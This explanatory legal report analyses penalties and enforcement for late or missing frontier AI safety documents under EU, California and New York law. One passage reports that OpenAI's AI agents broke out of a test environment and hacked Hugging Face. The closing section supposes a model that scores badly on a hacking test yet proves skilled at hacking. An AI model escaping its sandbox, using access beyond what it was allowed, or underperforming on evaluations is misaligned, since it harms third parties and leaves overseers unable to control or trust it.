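# Penalties and enforcement for late or missing frontier AI safety documentation

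## What must be published, by whom and by when

Frontier AI safety documentation consists of the reports and notices in which developers of the most capable AI models describe what those models can do, what large-scale harm they might cause and what the company does to prevent it. Developers first published these documents voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that this was already industry practice among the major companies, but finds that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have made many of these documents compulsory, and a company that fails to produce them now risks a penalty.

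The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text of the EU AI Act's basic documentation duties, which contains few deadlines. Most of the deadlines come from the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts that companies can follow to show they meet their duties. California's duties come from Senate Bill 53, and New York's come from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote.

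| Document | Who owes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | | |
| Technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose AI models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready before the model goes on the EU market (Code) |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Same providers | Those customers | Within 14 days of a request (Code) |
| Training-content summary | All providers, open-source ones included | The public | No date in Article 53 |
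| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Provider of that model | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| Safety and Security Framework | Code signatories with systemic-risk models | AI Office | Final two weeks before market entry; handed over within five business days |
| Model Report | Same signatories | AI Office | By market entry, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
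| Serious incident report | Same signatories | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **California and New York** | | | |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Changed version within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The public | "Before, or concurrently with" deployment |
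| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | State office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | State office | California 15 days, New York 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement (New York only) | Large frontier developers | State office | Before operating in the state; renewed at least every two years |

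The EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm WSGR noted in August 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems, did not delay the start of enforcement against model providers. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

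California's law has no grace period for older models, and probably has less need for one, because it requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. As the law is worded, a model from 2025 needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it. But a large developer's framework must cover all of its frontier models, including older ones.

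### Which companies the laws cover

Both state laws define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train such a model, which can be long before anyone outside the company can use it.

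A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 would owe only the lighter duties throughout 2027 and the heavier ones from 1 January 2028. A small laboratory whose parent company exceeds the threshold counts as large from the beginning. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment replaced New York's original compute-based test with California's revenue threshold.

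Smaller frontier developers owe a short transparency report and incident reports, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones owe the framework, the risk summaries in the transparency report, the regular summaries of internal-use risk and, in New York, the disclosure statement. (The civil penalties in both states also reach only large developers.)

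The EU has no revenue test, and its computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

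A provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its two-week notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that waits for the answer before it starts writing risks being late. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models, a much larger group below the systemic-risk category, owe only the basic documents. The Commission's rough test for these models is more than 10^23 operations plus the ability to generate language, images from text or video from text.

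How many companies the systemic-risk duties should cover is less clear. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They added that the 10^25 threshold may have been right when the Act passed and it covered a handful of models.

The two systems can treat the same company differently. In California, a start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report of a few lines and report any critical incident. In the EU, it has the full systemic-risk duties for that model, although the Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail. A company with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has full duties in the EU and none under either state law.

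The EU rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, but exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research. California's law states no territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers think it may apply to companies outside the state.

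### The state documents

A frontier AI framework has to cover ten topics. They include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses that threshold, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risk from its own internal use. The company, not the state, sets the thresholds, and it must then comply with its own framework. The California and New York frameworks cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster describes them as identical, but New York's text requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and California's does not contain those words. Large developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

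The basic transparency report covers only the company's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A system card or model card, the technical report that many developers already release with a new model,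 satisfies the duty if it contains the required items.

The report is due when the company deploys the model, and "deploy" means making it available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A limited release to a few paying customers therefore counts. A "substantially modified" model also needs a new report, but a large developer has a fair amount of control over when that requirement applies, because one of the ten topics in its framework is how it determines that a modification is substantial.

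Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for an unreleased model they use internally. Instead, large developers must send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months. California's go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. In California, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change.

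The states differ most on incident reports. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. New York requires one within 72 hours of the developer either determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In both states, the state office may designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule and accept compliance with it instead.

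New York's disclosure statement is closer to a registration than to a safety document. It lists the company's name, offices, main owners and contact people, and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material facts change. New York's office may also make rules that add reporting duties, including submitting the framework itself.

### The EU documents

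Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and prepare separate information for companies that want to build the model into their own products. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The Act itself only requires providers to draw up these documents and keep them current. The deadlines in the table come from the Code's transparency chapter, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises it. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office.

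artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the extra duties for models with systemic risk, which come on top of the basic ones. The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns them into documents. Its Framework resembles the state frameworks, but it also has to estimate when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The Model Report is much more demanding than a state transparency report. The company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, supply the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and outline its development plans for the next six months.

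A signatory that cannot finish the Model Report by release can take up to 15 more business days, but only if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the release, and the supporting evidence can come later. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a stronger one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a reference model.

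The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm and run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code covers more events than the state laws do. The theft of a model's weights would trigger the five-day deadline in the EU even if nobody was hurt, but both states count such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

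These timings bind only companies that signed the Code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A provider outside the Code must still meet the Act's duties, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and it has no fixed deadline for most documents.

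Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code begins a training run on 1 March 2027 that it plans to take past 10^26 operations. Its frontier AI framework should already be on its website for California and New York. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. The Code then gives it four weeks, until 12 April, to finalise its EU Framework, and five more business days to give the AI Office access. If it releases the model on 1 June, it must publish the transparency report and send the Model Report to the AI Office by that day. An accepted delay would move the Model Report deadline to 22 June. If the company then makes a material change to its safety thresholds on 10 June, it must give the AI Office the new version by 17 June and publish it by 10 July.

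### Publishing and handing over

The state laws require companies to publish documents, while the EU Act mostly requires companies to write them and give them to specific recipients. The training-content summary is the only document that Article 53 requires companies to publish. The AI Office gets technical documentation on request. Signatories give the office unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports, except for Model Report passages that national security law requires them to withhold. They need to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, but many publish anyway because California requires it.

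The EU regulator receives far more detail than the public does anywhere. Companies that publish under the state laws may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Anyone can check a developer's website on the day of a release to see whether a report required by state law is missing, whereas nobody outside the company and the AI Office is likely to know that a Model Report was late.

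California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The public will see incident reports only in anonymised, combined form, in yearly reports that start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

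## When a late document counts as a violation

A large developer that releases a frontier model and publishes its transparency report three weeks later has broken California's law, which requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. It is less certain that the state can collect a penalty for the delay, because the penalty comes from a separate clause that doesn't mention timing.

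California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced on Public.law, applies to a large frontier developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the law requires, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own frontier AI framework. This clearly covers a report that never appears, but it may not cover one that appears late.

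### Two readings of "fails to publish"

The law requires a company to publish a transparency report by the time of deployment. On a strict reading, a company that deploys without one violates the law that day. Publishing the report later may reduce the penalty, but it doesn't undo the violation.

On a lenient reading, the penalty applies only while the document remains unpublished. The word "compliant" describes the document's contents, and nothing in the clause refers to when it must be published. Once the company posts a full report on its website, it is no longer failing to publish it, so the Attorney General has no penalty to sue for.

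The best evidence for the lenient reading is in the same sentence of the statute. For incidents, the Legislature wrote "fails to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13", and that section contains the 15-day limit, so the penalty clearly covers late incident reports. The Legislature left out "as required by" for documents, and a company's lawyers could argue that the difference was deliberate. They could add that courts have traditionally resolved doubts about a penalty in favour of whoever would have to pay it.

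The strict reading is still the better one. Under the lenient reading, a company could release a model, wait for a letter from the Attorney General, publish its report the day the letter arrived and owe nothing, even though a late report does little for people who have already been using the model. The 30-day limit for publishing changes to a framework would be just as weak. The California Legislature gave "timely and accurate information" for the government and the public as a reason for the law, and a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill described transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability". The Legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which weakens the argument from doubt.

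The strict reading also need not be harsh, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and a court can set a small sum for a short delay. Legislators who want late compliance to erase a violation can write a cure period, a fixed time in which a company can fix a breach and avoid the penalty, but neither California nor New York included one.

Law firms don't seem to have treated lateness as a separate problem. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists failing to publish or update the framework as an example of a violation. Failing to update usually means failing to update on time, so the example fits the strict reading somewhat better, but the firm doesn't discuss lateness directly.

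A large developer must have a framework on its website for as long as it is a large developer, whereas the transparency report is tied to a release. If a company crosses the revenue threshold on 1 January and publishes its framework on 1 March, it has been in breach for two months. Publication ends the breach, but on the strict reading the two months still count as a violation.

If a company promises in its framework to publish a system card with every new model, a late card is a failure to comply with the framework. The Attorney General could sue on that ground, regardless of what "fails to publish" means. This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to write vaguer frameworks, so that they can still argue that a late card isn't a violation.

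Neither state requires intent or carelessness to penalize a company for a missing document. California's good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements. A company that forgot to upload its report has therefore committed the same violation as one that withheld it on purpose, although a court would presumably treat the deliberate delay as more severe.

No court or state agency appears to have interpreted the clause as of November 2026. The Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) both report that the claims are public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both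 present the case as one about unsafe testing, and neither mentions a late or missing document. A case about documents remains possible, since the California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

### New York's wording

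New York's penalty clause is section 1427 of the rewritten RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or Senate Bill 8828. Its core matches California's almost word for word. It has the same four grounds, the first of which is failure to publish or transmit a "compliant document". Like California's clause, it uses "as required by" for incidents but not for documents, so both readings are possible in New York too.

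There are four differences:

- New York has a higher maximum for a "subsequent violation", while California has one maximum for all violations.
- New York's clause expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations. California's clause reserves the penalty for the Attorney General, which has much the same effect on that penalty.
- A New York developer may argue that somebody else is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. This is of little use in a case about a late report, where the state doesn't have to prove any harm.
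- New York's act has no instruction to construe it liberally.

Only the last of these bears on lateness, and it makes the strict reading a little harder to defend in New York.

Section 1428, which covers the disclosure statement that large developers must file, also seems to support the lenient reading. The codified text, in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, penalises a developer that "fails to timely pay" its share of the supervising office's costs and charges $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its statement. A company could argue that New York's legislators knew how to penalise lateness and chose not to in section 1427. This comparison has little weight in California, because another state's legislature wrote section 1428 several months after California's law passed.

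The argument that a late document isn't a violation is weaker than it looks, even in New York. The neighbouring section uses "timely" only for payment. For the disclosure statement, it says "fails to file a disclosure as required by this section". A company that files 21 days late still owes the charges that built up before it filed, although filing stops further charges. So "fails to file" in that section covers late filing. A New York court would probably reach the same conclusion as a California court, though with less confidence.

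New York could settle much of this question by rule before a case reaches court. The new office within its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act, and those rules could define when a document counts as published or what a company must do after missing a deadline. California gave no agency a comparable general power. Its Office of Emergency Services can make rules about which federal incident-reporting standards to accept, and its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions, so a court or the Legislature will have to answer the question there.

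### Thin and heavily redacted reports

The duty is to publish a "compliant" document, so a company doesn't satisfy it by publishing something on release day that lacks a required item, however long the document is. A large developer that publishes a page of product information without the risk summaries has failed to publish a compliant document. If it adds the summaries three weeks later, the question is again whether the delay counts as a violation.

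But the required items are not very demanding. The company must summarise its risk assessments and their results, but the law sets no minimum length or level of detail. It must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and "none" would be a complete answer. The summary covers assessments carried out under the company's own framework, so a company whose framework requires few assessments can comply with a short report. California's law encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but expressly doesn't require them, so a report much thinner than competitors' reports isn't unlawful for that reason alone.

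A company that did no risk assessment would almost certainly have broken its own framework, which must describe how it reviews assessments before deciding to deploy. The Attorney General could sue on that ground even if the company's published report were technically complete because there was no assessment to summarise.

Redactions are lawful only if they are "necessary" for a purpose the laws allow, such as protecting trade secrets. The company decides this itself, without advance approval. It could easily defend blacking out the details of a test on biological weapons, but hiding how many outside evaluators it used would be much harder to justify. If a court found a redaction unnecessary, the redacted passage would count as a missing item, and the document would not be compliant. The evidence should be available, because the company has to keep the unredacted text and the Attorney General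 could demand it in an investigation.

A report that omits a result without marking the gap also breaks the rule that companies must describe their redactions. Companies may redact only the documents they publish, not the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the state.

A company could also accidentally miss the requirement to publish its report "clearly and conspicuously." The report must be on the developer's own website. A model card on a third-party hosting site, or a PDF that no page links to, probably doesn't meet the standard, and the company could discover months later that its report legally counts as unpublished.

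### Counting violations

Both states cap the penalty per violation, but neither defines a violation, so the maximum total penalty can depend heavily on how violations are counted. Suppose a company with no earlier violations releases two models on the same day, plans one system card for both and publishes it 21 days late. The figures for New York assume that the second violation in a single case counts as "subsequent".

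| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| By document | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| By model | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| By day | 21 | $21 million | $61 million |

Counting by document fits the wording best, since the company has failed to publish "a compliant document". This usually gives the same result as counting by model, because each new model needs a report. The joint card is a harder case, because each deployment creates its own duty to publish and a court could reasonably find two failures when one file is missing. The two methods give different results for the framework. One framework covers all of a company's models, so a company with five models and no framework has failed to publish only one document.

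Counting each day of delay as a separate violation is the weakest interpretation. New York's legislators wrote a daily penalty into section 1428, but neither section 1427 nor California's clause contains anything similar. Daily counting would also produce a strange result under New York's act, where a three-week delay could cost up to $61 million for a safety report but $21,000 for a disclosure statement. A longer delay could still raise the penalty by making the violation more severe.

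One late report might also break several rules. If the company's framework promises a report on release day, and its launch announcement claims that the release followed the framework, the company has arguably failed to publish, failed to follow its framework and made a misleading statement. The statute lists these as separate grounds, so an Attorney General could try to count three violations. A court might object to three penalties for one mistake.

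The word "subsequent" in New York's law is also ambiguous. It could mean any violation after the first, including another one in the same case, or only a violation that happens after a court has already penalised the company. A developer that missed two quarterly summaries would face a maximum of $4 million under the first reading and $2 million under the second.

The OpenAI case may give some indication of how California courts will count violations in AI cases, although it concerns a different statute. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the Attorney General is asking for $2,500 per violation. He has referred to 80 known incidents. One violation per incident would total only $200,000, so the state has good reason to argue for a different way of counting.

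### Previews and limited releases

A report can be late only after the company has deployed the model. Giving outsiders access doesn't count as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception clearly covers access for security testers who try to break a model before release, but not a preview that a company sells to 40 business customers.

Much of what companies call a preview falls between these. A company might give a model to a few hundred selected users for free and collect their feedback. The company could say its purpose is evaluation, but the users' purpose is to get their work done, and the definition doesn't make clear whose purpose counts. A business that tries a model for a month before deciding whether to buy it is evaluating the model in the everyday sense, but if that were enough, any free trial would be exempt. Since the exception lists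 evaluation together with development, it more likely means technical testing that helps the developer improve or assess its model. The instruction to read California's act liberally supports this reading, because a broad exception would let a company put a model into wide use for months before publishing anything.

A company can also put an unnamed model on a public comparison site, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The voting is a form of evaluation, so the exception probably applies if the test is short. The argument for the exception is weaker if the company leaves the model there and thousands of people use the site as a free chatbot.

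The statutes also don't settle whether a subsidiary or a joint-venture partner is a third party. They define "affiliate", but use the term only to add up revenue. So when a parent company's other divisions use a model in their products, that could count as either internal use or deployment.

A checklist on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, advises company lawyers to identify all uses that "may constitute 'deployment'" and to settle the meaning of undefined terms that determine when a deadline starts, such as when a company "discovers" an incident. This is sensible, but a company's own definition doesn't bind a court. It is safer for a company to have the transparency report ready before anyone outside it uses the model for real work.

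### Developers below $500 million

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish the short transparency report on time, a duty the National Law Review lists as already in effect for all frontier developers. But if such a company never publishes its report, neither state's penalty clause applies to it.

The final law requires a basic transparency report from every frontier developer but still penalizes only large ones. This gap may be partly a result of drafting, since a California Legislature analysis of the bill described the report as a duty of large developers. The Legislature also said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so it may have accepted the gap deliberately.

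The duty still has some legal effect. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the requirements are binding, so a company that ignores them violates California law, and the law protects employees who report it. The protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, at smaller developers as well as large ones. If a smaller developer fired a safety researcher for telling the Attorney General about a missing report, the researcher could sue, and the court could award attorney's fees. The developer could therefore pay more for firing the researcher than for failing to publish. New York's act contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

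California could also try to use its Unfair Competition Law, which, as Engadget summarises it, prohibits illegal or fraudulent business practices. A missing report is arguably an illegal practice, so the Attorney General could ask for $2,500 per violation and a court order to publish the report, much as he is asking the court to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. California's frontier AI law helps this argument because it states that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law. The company would reply that the state shouldn't use another statute to get around the Legislature's choice to spare smaller developers. No court appears to have decided the question.

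New York's daily charge seems meant only for large frontier developers, since only they have to file disclosure statements. The act applies the charge to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, which could include smaller companies. But it doesn't define "large frontier model", and the broad wording looks like loose drafting.

Neither reading always favours the same side. Suppose a fast-growing developer has revenue of $450 million in 2026, releases a model without a report in November 2027 and ends 2027 with revenue of $900 million. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, and the report is still missing. On the strict reading, the violation was complete in November, when the company was too small for a penalty. The Attorney General would do better to argue, using the idea behind the lenient reading, that the company is failing to publish for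 as long as the document doesn't exist.

### The EU Code's time limits

The EU's rules differ because most of the deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and isn't part of the AI Act. Article 101 of the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that has "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation". A signatory that hands over its Model Report two weeks after the Code's deadline has broken a commitment, but the Commission can't fine it for that alone. It has to show that the provider breached a duty in the Act.

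Missing a deadline in the Code will often be closely connected to a breach of the Act. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. If the Model Report wasn't ready when the model came out, the Commission may suspect that the assessment wasn't finished either, and releasing a model with an unfinished assessment could well breach the Act. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code's limits of between two and 15 days indicate what this means in practice. A signatory that misses a limit by several days would find it difficult to argue that the delay was reasonable, because it agreed to the limit in advance.

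A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines also can't rely on the Code to show that it meets its legal duties on that point and has to show compliance in some other way.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code can argue that its own schedule is adequate, but it can't rely on the extra 15 business days that the Code allows signatories in some cases. The Commission could also use the Code's time limits as a benchmark for what a careful provider would do, even though they don't bind the company. A non-signatory is therefore less certain about when a document is late than a signatory, which has fixed dates to meet.

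Some deadlines bind all providers, whether or not they have signed the Code. The Act gives providers two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, and missing that deadline is an infringement. The Commission can also replace a voluntary date with a binding one by formally requesting documents. Failing to comply with a request is a separate ground for a fine, as is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply. The rule on misleading or incomplete replies covers much of what the word "compliant" covers in the state laws.

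In the EU, unlike in the states, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This will rarely be hard to show for a late safety report, because the company chooses its own release date. A company that knew its report was unfinished and released the model anyway acted intentionally, and one that never checked was probably negligent. The requirement could help a provider that had good reason to believe its model was below the threshold, or one that learned about an incident late because a customer had concealed it.

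Article 101 is also clearer than the state laws about the effect of late compliance. When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement, which implies that providing the document late does not erase the infringement. A late document ends the infringement, but the Commission can still fine the provider for the period before it.

The Commission must also take into account the commitments a company made under the Code, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that followed nearly all of the Code could reasonably ask for a reduction, and the Commission might answer that a company that promised a date and missed it deserves less leniency. Lowering the fine probably fits the Code's purpose better, since the Code was meant to reward companies for signing.

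### Documents late before August 2026

The EU duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. A provider that released a model in October 2025 without the required documents, for example, was already in breach. Providers of models released before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

If the documents were still missing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began, the infringement continued into the period when the Commission can act on it. It is less certain how much of the delay the Commission can count. A provider would argue that only the days from 2 August 2026 matter. The Commission could answer that the duty existed throughout and that the gravity of a breach depends on its whole history.

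It's much harder to justify a fine if the company finished the documents in, say, March 2026. Article 101 has no express rule for this. In the Commission's favour, the documents were already compulsory and the Act had announced the fines in 2024, so the provider couldn't claim surprise. But the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the EU's courts have applied the principle behind this rule to company fines. In October 2025, the Commission had no power to fine anyone under Article 101. A provider that fixed its breach before August 2026 therefore has a strong argument that it can't be fined, although the EU's courts haven't yet decided the question.

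Past delays may still cause trouble for a provider. The Commission can now ask when the provider completed a document, and a misleading answer would be a new infringement. A record of missed deadlines could also make it harder to argue that a later delay was an innocent mistake.

### A report 21 days late

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has signed the Code and has no earlier violations. On Monday 1 February 2027 it releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to paying customers in California, New York and the EU. It publishes its safety report on its website 21 days later, on Monday 22 February, and sends the AI Office its Model Report the same day.

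In California the report was due on day 0. On the strict reading, the company has committed one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The delay was short and the report was complete when it came, so a court would probably set a lower sum. If the company's launch page already listed the model's release date, languages, intended uses and the other basic items, only the risk summaries were late, which should reduce the penalty further. On the lenient reading, the Attorney General could have sued during the three weeks but has no claim after day 21. Hardly any investigation moves that quickly, so in practice the company would pay nothing, unless it had promised in its framework to publish on release day.

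The result is the same in New York, as is the maximum for a first violation, though there is slightly more doubt about the strict reading. If the company had also forgotten its disclosure statement and filed it on day 21, the office could charge $21,000 after notice and a hearing. Unlike the penalty for the safety report, that amount would be certain.

In the EU the company may have been on time. The Code allows an extension of up to fifteen business days, which from 1 February runs to 22 February. If the company gave the AI Office an interim report without delay, and the AI Office considers that it acted in good faith, it has kept its commitment. Without the interim report, it missed the Code's deadline by 21 days. The Commission would then have to show that the company breached the Act itself, perhaps by releasing the model before it had finished assessing the risks, and that it did so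 intentionally or negligently. The same test would apply to a company that never signed the Code, but neither the company nor the Commission could rely on a fixed deadline.

If the company had instead sold a preview to 40 customers on 18 January, the report would be 35 days late in both states. If some of those customers were in the EU, the Code's extension would probably have run out on 8 February, and the Model Report would have been two weeks late.

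## How the European Commission can fine a developer

The Commission doesn't automatically fine a company that sends its Model Report three weeks late. It must first learn of the delay, gather evidence, send the company a provisional case and consider the reply. It can drop the matter at any of these points, because Article 101 of the AI Act permits fines but doesn't require them.

According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, so a national regulator in France or Ireland can't fine a company for missing model documentation. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that this avoids a weakness of EU data protection law. That law is enforced by 27 national authorities, and critics say some of them have too few resources.

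Articles 88 to 94 of the Act set out the Commission's powers of investigation, and Article 101 covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) contains most of the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power to fine began. The Commission had consulted on a draft in March and April. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected to large parts of the draft and got a few of the changes it wanted.

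### How a case begins

The AI Office will notice many failures itself, because companies that signed the Code should send it their Frameworks and Model Reports, and it can compare a model's release date with the documents it has received. Under Article 89, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the office may monitor whether providers comply with the Act and adhere to approved codes of practice. It can therefore ask about a missed Code deadline, even though missing one isn't in itself a breach of the Act.

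Article 89 also gives downstream providers, which are companies that build an AI system on somebody else's model, the right to complain. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complainant has to sign a form, explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. Complainants can't be anonymous, but the Commission handles complaints confidentially. A software company that asked a model provider for technical information and heard nothing for two months would have good grounds to complain, but it might hesitate because its product depends on that provider.

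Members of the public have no equivalent right. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from any person or organisation, but not about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the documentation duties. A journalist who notices that a provider never published its training-content summary can write to the AI Office, but the letter has no formal status. People with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees, can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool if a violation could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. A falsified safety report would probably meet that test, but it is less clear that a late one would.

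The AI Office's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also send it a "qualified alert" about systemic risk. The panel would normally do this because it thought a model was dangerous, not because a document was late. But it can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, and the answer could reveal that an evaluation report doesn't exist.

### Requests for information

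In a documentation case, the request for information is probably the Commission's most important tool. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong answer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their mistakes.

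The Act sets no minimum time for answering. The Commission chooses the deadline and can extend it if the provider gives good reasons before it expires.

A company that sends its answer in the last hour risks missing the deadline, because under the European Commission's implementing regulation a digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. If the company sends its file on a Friday evening and the Commission acknowledges it on Monday, the company has arguably missed a Friday deadline. It would have a good defence against a fine, because the Commission must first show intent or negligence. A file that the Commission can't open counts as not received, although the sender gets a chance to fix the problem.

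The Commission depends heavily on these answers because it has no express power to inspect a model provider's offices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office the power to inspect offices, copy records and question staff, but only when investigating certain AI systems (finished products such as chatbots). If the Commission suspects that a company completed a model's risk assessment after releasing the model, it has to ask the company for the completion date and rely on the threat of a fine to deter a false answer.

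### Evaluating the model

The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act if the information it has requested isn't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

This will seldom be necessary for a late report, but it might be for a suspicious one. For example, if a provider reported that its model did badly on a test of hacking skill, and customers soon found that it was very good at hacking, the AI Office could have the test run again.

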